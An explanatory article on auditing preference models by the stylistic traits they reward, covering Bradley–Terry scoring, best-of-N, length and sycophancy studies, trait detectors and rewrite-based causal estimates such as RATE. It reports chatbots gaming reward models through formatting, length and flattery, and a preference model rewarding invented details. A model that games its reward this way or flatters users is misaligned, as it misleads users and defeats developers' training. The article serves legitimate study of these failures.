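# Auditing preference models by the response traits they reward

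## Preference models and what a style audit asks

A preference model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a chatbot's answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers build such models because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an everyday question. Much of the literature calls them "reward models" because the score serves as the reward when developers train a chatbot. An audit by traits takes a list of features that an answer can have, such as bullet points, great length, flattery or a hedge in every sentence, and measures how each one changes the score.

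The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a prompt asking how to sleep better to illustrate format. A plain answer might say in one sentence to go to bed at a fixed time, avoid caffeine late in the day, and keep the bedroom dark and quiet. A bulleted answer might give the same advice as three bullet points. If a preference model scores the bulleted answer higher, the layout must be the reason, because almost nothing else differs. A chatbot trained to score well with that model might then start to answer everything in bullets.

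### From comparisons to a score

Preference models are trained on large sets of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. People supply the labels in some datasets and language models supply them in others. The datasets examined in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) include one with about 50,000 votes from users of a public site for comparing chatbots, and two in which GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

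The network usually starts as a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI converted one for InstructGPT, an early chatbot. The developers removed the last layer of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, the layer that picks the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. In the version Lambert gives as standard, a small added layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into the score.

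Nobody tells the network what score an answer ought to have. The data hold only choices, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has some positive strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Scores are easier to work with if they can take any value, negative ones included, so one writes each strength as p = eʳ and divides top and bottom by e^(r₁). That gives

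P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the plain sleep answer scores 2 and the bulleted one scores 3. The difference is 1 point, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The preference model in effect predicts that about 73 out of 100 annotators would pick the bulleted answer. Equal scores give 50%, a 2-point difference gives 88%, and a 3-point difference gives 95%.

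Fitting the network means adjusting its weights until these predictions agree with the recorded choices. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the bulleted answer. If the annotator picked the plain answer, it is 1.31, and the weights change more, bringing the two scores closer together.

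Training can turn annotators' habits into score bonuses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several open preference models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A model that could detect only list formatting would fit those choices best by giving lists a bonus of about 0.64 points, since σ(0.64) is about 0.655. A real model takes the whole text as input, so the percentage isn't enough to determine whether it rewards the list itself or the fuller content that may tend to come in lists.

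The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies preferences by giving each answer a single score. If half of the annotators love bullet points and the other half hate them, the best fit is a tie, just as it would be if nobody cared.

### Why only differences within a prompt carry meaning

Adding 10 points to the scores of both sleep answers leaves the difference between them at 1, the predicted preference at 73%, and the penalty unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the stronger point that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing the model's predicted choices. Training therefore determines the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not how high or low both scores are overall.

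The sign of a score means nothing on its own, so a negative score doesn't mean that an answer is bad. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for explaining preference models, shows a pair of answers with scores of 3.609 and −3.125. Only the 6.7-point difference matters, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it gives the higher-scored answer about a 99.9% chance of being preferred. For the same reason, an answer about contract law that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than an answer about sleep that scores 3.

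An auditor can easily mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of style. If a preference model gives high scores to all answers to how-to questions, and chatbots use bullets mostly in those answers, then bulleted answers will score higher on average across a mixed collection, even if the bullets have no effect on the score. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing answers to the same prompt, then averaging the differences across prompts.

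### What developers do with the score

One use is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm alters the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, over and over across a large stock of prompts. Unchecked, this would chase the score wherever it led, including into strange text on which nobody ever trained the preference model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the base model, meaning the chatbot as it stood before this stage. The penalty grows with the gap between the probabilities that the two versions assign to possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the balance as a single quantity β, the optimisation strength: the larger β is, the more the score counts against the penalty. (Other papers attach a coefficient to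 the penalty instead, and theirs is then 1/β.)

The other use, best-of-N, draws N answers from the chatbot, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the chatbot's weights. If a chatbot uses bullets in a quarter of its answers about sleep, and the preference model always scores a bulleted answer above a plain one, then setting N to 8 raises the share of bulleted answers from 25% to 90%, because the user gets a plain answer only when all eight draws are plain. Developers can serve the winning answers directly or fine-tune the chatbot on them. In a related method, Zhang and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and trained the chatbot on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

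### Why style is the natural thing to audit

A preference model gives each answer a score without reasons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which tries to build a preference model whose internal features people can read, describes conventional ones as producing "opaque reward signals". If an answer scores 3 and one of those points came from its bullets, the score doesn't show that. Someone who wants the reasons has to infer them from outside the model, by seeing which answers score high and how the score changes when an answer changes.

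People also audit preference models for accuracy and depth of knowledge. According to *RewardExplainer*, existing explanation methods typically start from broad qualities such as correctness and clarity. Style deserves particular attention because it is so easy to imitate. The chatbot has to give better advice about sleep to earn a higher score through content, but it can raise its score through layout just by producing three bullets, which it can do on any subject. Zhang and colleagues argue that manipulating format is usually easier than improving quality, so a chatbot under training will tend to exploit it.

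Preference models also learn to favor a style from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started from a set of comparisons with every bold or list-formatted example removed. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was marked as preferred. They tested the preference model on 200 such pairs per format. Without the additions, it scored the list version higher in 51% of pairs. Adding list pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data (no more than about 500 pairs) raised this to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Someone skimming the training data would probably miss a few hundred pairs like these, which seems to me a good part of the case for testing the finished model as well as reading its data.

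Another reason to audit a preference model before using it is that training a chatbot against it is the expensive step, and a fault found afterwards means repeating it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, argue for examining the preference model directly, before anyone optimises a chatbot against it. Their method only requires submitting answers to the model and reading its scores, with no access to the network's internals.

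A reward for bullets is not necessarily a defect, since three steps may well read better as a list. Whether it counts as bias depends on a standard outside the preference model, such as what people choose when the content is equal.

### Two studies from 2023

Current trait audits draw heavily on two papers from October 2023, one about flattery and one about length. The chatbots in those papers are long out of date, but later work still builds on both study designs.

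Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human choices encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, with a weighted sum of the 23 features in place of the score difference. On comparisons not used for fitting, the formula predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, against about 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The features thus predicted people's choices nearly as well as the large network did, though this doesn't prove that the network relied on the same traits. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most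 predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's probability of being chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced one trait, length, through the whole process in three settings. One setting used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. There, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) and the score by 0.82 points. Within bins of answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02 points, or 2% of the total gain. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The share of the gain not explained by longer answers was 27% in a setting with machine-made comparisons and 53% in one built on technical questions.

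Singhal and colleagues also replaced the preference model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the original chatbot, from before this training, in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for one trained with the real preference model. The judges were language models, which Singhal and colleagues warn may themselves favour length. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave longer text than the length-only training did but won only 48% of the time.

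### Three questions that are easy to run together

One question in a style audit is which traits go with high scores. An auditor can collect many answers to the sleep prompt and compare the average scores of those with and without bullets. But real answers differ in more than layout. The formatted sleep answer in Lambert's book has headings and lists, but it also recommends morning light and suggests seeing a clinician if the problem persists. If it scores higher than the plain one, the extra advice may be the reason.

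*Which traits cause high scores?* Answering this requires changing the layout while keeping the advice fixed, because simple correlation can conflate several features, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues had language models make minimal rewrites of answers, adding or removing one trait, and averaged the resulting differences in score. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open preference model, had no preference for lists across a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one on how-to questions about everyday tasks. The sleep prompt is close to those how-to questions. Even a well-controlled result therefore applies only to a particular population of prompts.

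*Which traits will the trained chatbot show?* This depends on what the base model already writes as well as on whether the preference model rewards a trait such as bullets. Shapira and colleagues show that if a base model almost always or almost never displays a trait, moderate optimisation pressure hardly changes the rate, because the responses vary too little. The method of optimisation may also matter. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N with the preference model behind Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, the selected answers repeated users' mistaken attributions of poems less often. This error became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. The two tests started from different chatbots and used different prompts, so they don't isolate the cause, but anyone looking only at the preference model would have had to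 predict the same direction for both.

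## What counts as a stylistic trait

Before asking whether a preference model rewards a trait, an auditor has to decide which answers have it. Bullets are easy to spot, but two readers may disagree about flattery. Wang and colleagues define a trait, which they call an "attribute", as a description in words together with a classifier that returns 1 for any text with the trait and 0 for any text without it. The audit's results therefore apply to the texts the classifier picks out, even where a reader of the description would expect different ones. An audit by traits will miss any style that nobody can put into a phrase, because it isn't a trait under this definition.

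A trait can also be a quantity. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers remove one bias from a preference model. They describe answers using "feature maps". A feature map φ(x, y) takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, such as the answer's length. The prompt has to be an input because some traits depend on it. For example, "Yes, that's right" is agreement only if it responds to something the user wrote.

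Measuring a trait as a number keeps more information than recording a yes or no, but sorting answers into two groups requires a cut-off. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) present a method for editing a trained preference model so that it depends less on seven named traits. For one test, they collected 1,000 pairs in which people had rejected the longer answer, counting an answer as longer only if it was at least 1.3 times the length of the other. A cut-off of 1.1 would have included many pairs that most readers would call equally long.

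### Detectors and their errors

The simplest detectors count symbols. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure five traits with simple counts: an answer's characters, its paragraph breaks, its exclamation marks, the double asterisks that produce bold text in Markdown (the formatting notation that chatbots use), and the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt. Such counts take little compute and give the same result each time.

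Counting symbols mismeasures style when the symbols don't correspond to what they usually stand for. Every bold passage begins and ends with a double asterisk, so three separate bold words in an answer count as six markers, while one paragraph entirely in bold counts as two. In Python, a double asterisk raises a number to a power, and an exclamation mark before an equals sign means "not equal". An answer with a few lines of code can therefore register as having bold text and an excited tone when it has neither.

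Word lists are a little closer to meaning. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues planted rewards for known traits in a preference model to see whether their search method would propose them. One trait was opening with an affirmative filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", which they detected by matching text patterns. This suits a habit that uses a few fixed phrases, though a bare list of openers would also catch "Certainly not". Hedging is harder to detect this way. A list containing "may", "might" and "perhaps" catches "you may take two tablets", which gives permission, and misses "the evidence for this is thin", which is a hedge. A longer list catches more hedges but also produces more false alarms.

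A language model can recognise a hedge that uses none of the listed words, but it's hard to find out how often the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues had language models add 17 traits to answers, then had GPT-5-mini check whether each rewritten answer had the requested trait. When the trait was ending with "Hope this helps!", which a simple text search could have checked, GPT-5-mini found it in 99.7% of cases. When the trait was using long bullets or paragraphs instead of punchy lines "suited to TikTok pacing", the figure was 77.3%. In the other 22.7%, the rewriting model may not have changed the answer enough, or GPT-5-mini may have applied a different threshold for the trait. Someone would have to label a sample by hand to separate the two.

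The instructions to a language model can also include a judgement in what looks like a description. Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check chatbot answers for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary verbosity, and told it to report a trait only if it was "present and unwarranted". The resulting rate of flattery therefore includes only flattery that Claude considers out of place, which may be what a developer wants to know. Detection also depends on the language model's knowledge, because a model that makes the same mistake as a user won't flag an answer that agrees with the user.

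### A test for style

Calling a trait "stylistic" suggests that it concerns how an answer says something rather than what it says. A test for this is whether the trait could change while the answer's claims stay the same. Claims here are everything the answer asserts or advises about the matter the user raised.

When Wang and colleagues studied formatting, they in effect applied this test by telling the rewriting models to preserve the answer's factual content. Their default instructions didn't require this, because many of the traits they examined can't be added without changing the content. Those instructions asked only for roughly the same length, style and tone, and warned generally against needless changes.

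Bullet points pass easily, at least for advice such as the sleep tips. (An argument is a less comfortable case, since breaking it into bullets tends to remove the "because" and "therefore" that connect its steps.)

Length passes the test for some changes but not others. A writer can double the length of the sleep answer by giving each tip twice, which adds no claims, or by also recommending morning light and a cooler bedroom. A character count shows the same increase in both cases, so the test has to apply to a particular change in an answer rather than to length in general.

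Shinoda and colleagues give an example of two answers that differ in both style and content. Both explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, uses bold phrases and exclamation marks, and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. A preference model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the false answer's higher score to its formatting, and the order reversed after they suppressed the neurons most strongly correlated with their five traits. But the original gap was under 0.02 points, close to a tie, and the pair alone can't show whether the model favoured the false answer for its style or its content.

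Hedging can also be either substance or style. Removing the hedges from "melatonin may help some people sleep" changes the claim, and makes it inaccurate if the evidence is mixed. But an editor could cut most of the hedges from "it might perhaps be worth possibly considering an earlier bedtime" without changing the advice.

Whether flattery counts as a stylistic trait depends on what the user asked. Opening an answer about sleep with "Great question!" doesn't change the information about sleep. But if the user asks whether their essay is good, "this is a superb essay" is the substance of the answer, and it is false if the essay is poor.

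Agreement with a false belief is not a stylistic trait. Suppose a user writes that a glass of wine before bed makes for deeper sleep. An answer that agrees and one that disagrees make opposite claims, even if their tone is similar. Liu and colleagues' detector nevertheless counts both flattery and agreement with a wrong or unsupported view as sycophancy. When they trained a small Llama chatbot against their edited preference model, Claude classified 3% of its answers as sycophantic, compared with 11% after training against the unedited one. With 100 test prompts, that's a difference of about eight answers, and it's unclear from the combined figure whether the chatbot flattered users less or corrected more mistakes.

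An invented quotation can look like a rhetorical flourish, but it counts as substance because it adds the claim that somebody said those words. For prompts about events that never happened, Wang and colleagues' search found the trait of including a brief, uncited quotation attributed to a named official or agency. They then wrote a broader trait by hand, giving specific invented details about the event, and found that Skywork-V2-8B scored answers with such details 2.52 points higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a predicted preference of about 93%. An auditor who classified the quotation as style would have missed that the model was rewarding fabrication.

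### Published lists that mix the two

Liu and colleagues describe their seven traits as superficial: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Formatting and emoji count as stylistic. Sycophancy doesn't when it means agreeing with something false, and confidence and hedging don't when the wording reflects how strong the evidence is. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks they use, has a category called "superficial quality bias" that includes sycophancy and concreteness. It's hard to see how an answer could become more concrete without adding specific claims.

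Wang and colleagues did not limit their search to style, and about a dozen of their 17 candidate traits change what the answer asserts or advises. These include recommending speaking to a mental health professional, claiming to have just run a search, and, when a user wants help with something unethical, describing the mistakes that get people caught. Tripling the spaces between words is among the few that change only the presentation.

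Lists that mix stylistic traits with other traits complicate measurement, because isolating a trait's effect requires changing that trait while holding everything else fixed. An auditor can do this with triple spacing, but adding an invented quotation also changes the answer's accuracy. The measured effect then includes the preference model's reward or penalty for that change in accuracy, so an auditor can still report it, but not as the effect of style alone.

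### How the wording of a trait changes the result

Detail and length are different traits. A 50-word answer about sleep that gives a bedtime, a cut-off hour for coffee and a room temperature is more detailed than a 300-word answer that keeps repeating the same three tips. Many answers are both detailed and long, so detectors for the two traits will often agree, and an auditor may measure one trait while writing about the other without noticing.

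Answers of nearly the same length can also differ in verbosity, as Liu and colleagues' results show. They drew many answers from each of two chatbots and kept the ones that an unedited preference model scored highest. In one setting, the top-scoring answers from a Llama chatbot averaged 263 words, and Claude marked 72% of them as unnecessarily verbose. In another, those from a Qwen chatbot averaged 265 words, and Claude marked 65% as unnecessarily verbose.

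A small change in how a trait is described can reverse the sign of its measured effect. Wang and colleagues' method repeatedly rewords promising traits and measures each version again. One series of rewordings began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the score by 0.40 points on average. The next version, repeated or doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. "Extra spacing between words" raised it by 0.91, and "triple spaces between words" raised it by 0.41. They measured each version on a new batch of prompts, so some of the difference between the last two may be due to the prompts. Still, an auditor whose list had a single entry for "sloppy typing" could have reported either a penalty or a reward, depending on which kind of sloppiness the rewriting model produced.

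Lamparth and colleagues used two reasonable ways of detecting sycophancy, and only one showed a reliable link between sycophancy and answer length. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. When a language model read the full answers and labelled those that endorsed the poster, the endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for chatbot and prompt. When the researchers instead used two-way verdicts elicited separately from the chatbots, the difference was 15 characters, and its 95% interval included zero.

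### Spurious and relevant features

Lamparth and colleagues offer a formal way to sort features that doesn't mention claims at all. Let R(x, y) be the true reward, meaning how good answer y to prompt x really is, and let φ₁, …, φ_K be the features on the list. Feature φᵢ is *spurious* if, once the prompt and all the other features are known, the expected true reward doesn't depend on φᵢ:

E[R | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] = E[R | x, every φⱼ except φᵢ],

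where the averages run over the audit set. Any other feature is *structurally relevant*.

Whether length is relevant or spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose the true reward of an answer about sleep is the number of good tips in it, and longer answers usually contain more of them. If length is the only feature on the list, it helps predict the true reward, so it is relevant. If the list also includes the number of good tips, length becomes spurious, because an answer with three good tips has a true reward of 3 whether it is 60 words long or 100.

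The definition therefore presupposes a fixed list of features. It also needs an audit set, and whether a feature counts as stylistic can change with the prompts and answers in that set. Lamparth and colleagues further require that no feature be an exact weighted sum of the others on that set. If every tip took exactly 20 words, for example, there would be no answers with the same number of tips but different lengths to compare. They also assume "feature realizability", which ordinarily means that the listed features can express the true reward.

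The largest assumption is that there is a true reward, R. Nobody can look up the true reward of an answer, and where users disagree about bullet points, it's doubtful that a single one exists. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Separating them more finely requires additional evidence, such as deliberate changes to answers or trusted labels of quality. Without that evidence, their definition tends to classify features as relevant, often including length, because length correlates with useful content.

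The formal distinction between relevant and spurious traits does not match the distinction between style and substance. Numbering the steps in an answer is purely stylistic, but it is relevant if readers follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph and ease of following is part of what makes an answer good. One of Wang and colleagues' candidates, adding a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video, is substantive, but it would be spurious if it made the ideas no better for the people who asked. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in practice, anyone who sets out to remove a preference for a feature has already declared that feature spurious.

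## What it means for a trait to be rewarded

The reward gap for bullets is the average score of answers with bullets minus the average score of answers without them. It includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups. The controlled effect is the change in score when someone adds or removes the bullets and leaves everything else in the answer alone. People say "the model rewards bullets" about both quantities, but the two can differ greatly.

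Suppose a toy preference model responds to only two things in an answer about sleep. It gives 2 points if the answer is complete, meaning that it covers everything the user needs, and 0.5 points if the answer has bullets. The chatbot uses bullets in 40% of its answers. Of the bulleted answers, 75% are complete, against 25% of the others, perhaps because the chatbot tends to use a list when it has many points to cover. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

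| Kind of answer | Number | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, complete | 300 | 2.5 |
| Bullets, incomplete | 100 | 0.5 |
| No bullets, complete | 150 | 2 |
| No bullets, incomplete | 450 | 0 |

The bulleted answers average 2 points and the others average 0.5, so the reward gap is 1.5. Adding bullets to any single answer raises its score by only 0.5, which is the controlled effect. The remaining 1 point of the gap comes from completeness, which adds 2 points to an answer and is 50 percentage points more common among the bulleted answers.

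Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't remove this extra point, because all 1,000 answers could come from the one prompt about sleep. Answers from a different chatbot could reverse the sign of the reward gap. If only 25% of its bulleted answers were complete and 75% of its other answers were, the same preference model would show a gap of −0.5, and an auditor might report that it penalises bullets.

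The reward gap still correctly describes how much higher bulleted answers score on average. Best-of-N applied to the first chatbot will pick bulleted answers more often than the half point alone would suggest, because those answers are usually the complete ones. The controlled effect is what the chatbot would gain by changing only its layout.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues call the reward gap a natural definition of what a preference model favours, but they didn't use it because answers with a given trait may be too rare to sample. Five of their 17 candidate traits, including triple spacing and the ending "Hope this helps!", had a rate of 0.0% in the sampled answers. If no sampled answer has a trait, the reward gap can't be calculated because there is no average for answers with that trait.

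### Regression on many traits at once

An auditor who has only existing answers can try to separate the traits by regression. This means measuring traits φ₁, …, φ_K in every answer and finding the weights that make

score ≈ b₀ + b₁φ₁ + … + b_Kφ_K

as accurate as possible, usually by minimising the average squared error. The weight b₁ then estimates how much the score differs between answers that are one unit apart on φ₁ and equal on every other listed trait. In the toy model, a regression on bullets and completeness returns 0.5 and 2 exactly. It can do so because the data contain complete answers both with and without bullets, and incomplete ones of both kinds too.

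If the list omits completeness, the weight on bullets becomes 1.5, the same as the reward gap. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The weight on a trait absorbs the effect of whatever the list leaves out, in proportion to how much more of it the answers with the trait have. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) proposes gauging an estimate's exposure to this bias by fidelity (how well the auditor's description captures the rest of the text) and overlap (whether comparable texts exist both with and without the trait). Improving one tends to worsen the other. For example, if the auditor described every answer in enough detail, no bulleted answer would have an unbulleted match.

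Even when the auditor lists the right trait, errors in detecting it can distort the weights. Suppose a language model labels completeness correctly in 95% of the toy answers, and its errors are unrelated to bullets. The weight on bullets is then 0.74 rather than 0.5. At 80% accuracy it is 1.2, so most of the original error remains despite completeness being listed. The same arithmetic applies if the auditor uses length as a stand-in for completeness and the two match in 80% of answers. Length then gets a weight of almost 1 point, although it doesn't affect the toy model's scores.

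It is also hard to separate the effects of traits that nearly duplicate each other. Word count and sentence count rise and fall together, so few answers differ in one but not the other, and a slightly different sample can shift the regression weight between them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) addresses this with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to relate the scores AI evaluators gave to cover letters to 19 features such as comma counts, readability and sentiment. The penalty keeps the weights stable, but it also shrinks them and tends to spread weight across similar features, so a single weight no longer estimates the effect of changing that feature.

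The same study left out a twentieth feature, the letter's similarity to the applicant's CV, when evaluators saw only the letter. They couldn't have responded to a CV they hadn't read, so any weight on that feature would have come from something else. Auditors rarely have such a clear reason to rule out a trait.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe length as a mediator of several mechanisms, meaning that other changes to an answer affect the score partly by changing its length. For example, adding a tip about morning light makes the sleep answer longer. If the regression includes length, the weight on tips reflects the difference in score between an answer with the extra tip and an equally long answer that fills the space with something else. The auditor may want this comparison, but a chatbot that simply adds a tip also makes its answer longer.

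Some audits report weights in standard deviations, which makes traits with different units comparable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) does this for the rewards in several training environments, using features such as the number of question marks and whether the response has a list, bold text or a heading. A standardised weight depends on how common the trait is. In the toy model, bullets have a standardised weight of 0.22. If the chatbot used bullets in 4% of its answers instead of 40%, that weight would fall to 0.11, even though bullets would still be worth half a point.

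Another summary is the share of the variation in scores that a trait explains, which depends on what else is already in the regression. Bullets alone explain 42% of the variation in the toy scores. Added after completeness, they explain only another 3.5%, because completeness already accounts for most of what the two have in common. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* enters a judge's harmfulness score first and then adds the text features, so any variation the two share counts towards harmfulness. Even so, in the Therapy Talk environment, the harmfulness score alone explained almost none of the variation.

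Lamparth and colleagues call the weights in such a regression "linear reliance." They point out that the weights depend on the audit set as well as the preference model, and describe association rather than cause. The weights also change with the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so an auditor should subtract each prompt's averages from the scores and trait measurements before fitting the regression.

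### Counterfactual pairs

An auditor can make matching answers instead of looking for them, which is the purpose of Wang and colleagues' rewrites. A language model (the rewriter) takes a prompt, a chatbot's answer and a description of the trait, and produces one version of the answer that has the trait and another that lacks it. The preference model scores both versions. The auditor subtracts the score without the trait from the score with it, then averages the differences over many answers and prompts. In the toy model, every pair gives a difference of 0.5, whether or not the answer is complete, so the average is 0.5 whichever chatbot supplied the answers.

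Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, put this in the language of causal inference. Let Y(1) be an answer with the trait and Y(0) the same answer without it. The controlled effect is then the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the preference model's score and X the prompt. Only one of the two answers normally exists, and the rewriter has to supply the other.

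Real preference models may reward a trait more in some answers than in others. Suppose bullets added 0.8 points to the score of a complete answer and 0.2 to that of an incomplete one, with the same mix of answers as before. Removing bullets from the answers that have them would lower the score by 0.65 points on average. Adding them to the answers that lack them would raise it by only 0.35, since most of those answers are incomplete. Reber and colleagues call these the average effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU). The overall effect, 0.47, is their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group. An auditor who wants to know how much a chatbot could gain by using more bullets needs the ATU.

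Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the version with the stronger trait scores higher, not by how much. A high win rate is not evidence of a large effect, because the bulleted version in the toy model would win every time even if bullets were worth only 0.01 points.

To reduce costs, Wang and colleagues usually made only the version with the trait and used the original answer as the version without it. This works for triple spacing because no original had it. But another trait was telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows responsible scepticism, and 33.1% of the originals for that trait already did this. In those pairs both versions have the trait, which will tend to pull the measured effect towards zero.

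### Why one rewrite is not enough

Language models that rewrite text change things that nobody asked them to change. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whatever the instruction. In one example, they asked it to make a film review start with a consonant instead of a vowel. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the rewrite begins "Great to see some of my favorite stars". The preference model's score rises from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, even though the rewrite also fixed the typos.

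The same error occurs in the toy model if every original has typos that lower its score by 0.3 points and the rewriter always fixes them. Adding bullets to a plain answer then appears to raise the score by 0.8 points, because the rewrite gains both the bullets and the correction. Removing bullets from a bulleted answer lowers its score by only 0.2, because the correction makes up for part of the loss. With 60% plain and 40% bulleted answers, the average estimated effect is 0.56. The two errors nearly cancel only because typos are equally common in both groups and the groups are similar in size.

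RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original state of the trait. It then compares the two rewrites and discards the score of the original. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the trait and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. If the original has the trait, the difference is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

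If the original lacks it, the difference is

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging the first kind of difference estimates the ATT, averaging the second estimates the ATU, and averaging all the differences estimates the overall effect. For the film review, the second rewrite begins "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" and scores −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. In the toy model with typos, RATE compares a clean bulleted answer with a clean plain one and gets 0.5.

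Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the trait W, the features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features ξ that it may change (such as spelling). They assume that the rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution in both directions. It mustn't fix more typos when adding bullets than when removing them. They also assume that the score is a sum,

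R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ),

so that the trait is worth the same whatever the spelling. The expected contribution of ξ is then equal in the two rewrites and drops out of the difference, leaving only the effect of W. For bounded scores and independently sampled answers, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers n grows.

Both assumptions can fail. A second rewrite may polish the text further than the first did, giving the twice-rewritten version an advantage. If a preference model rewards bullets only in tidy text, RATE measures their value in the tidy text that GPT-4o writes, not in the untidy originals. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate.

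### How RATE did in tests

The review example comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known in advance, because the first letter of a review shouldn't matter to a preference model. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel and scored them with FsfairX. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the reward gap and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

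Another experiment measured the effect of length on the scores of a small classifier that judges whether a review is positive. It used samples of about 9,000 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, and in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The gap between the classifier's scores for long and short reviews grew accordingly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

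These experiments show that RATE can return zero when the true effect is about zero. They give less reason to trust the size of a non-zero estimate. A third experiment comes closer to testing that, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. Reber and colleagues changed how often helpful answers were also complex, which shouldn't alter the effect of helpfulness on the score. The reward gap grew as the two traits became more closely linked. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, RATE's more so, but the true effect was unknown.

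On preference models in actual use, RATE gave much smaller effects than the reward gap for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported rewards for length may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages, but one of their own examples gives a reason for caution. The preference model ArmoRM scored an answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.134. It scored a longer rewrite, which also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs", at 0.174, and a second rewrite, meant to make the answer short again, at 0.163. The apparent effect of length fell from 0.040 to 0.010 when the longer rewrite was compared with the second rewrite instead of the original. But the first point in the second rewrite is still longer than in the original, so comparing the two rewrites may involve a smaller change in length as well as fewer unwanted edits. RATE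 treats "longer" as a yes-or-no trait and doesn't fix how much longer the answer becomes.

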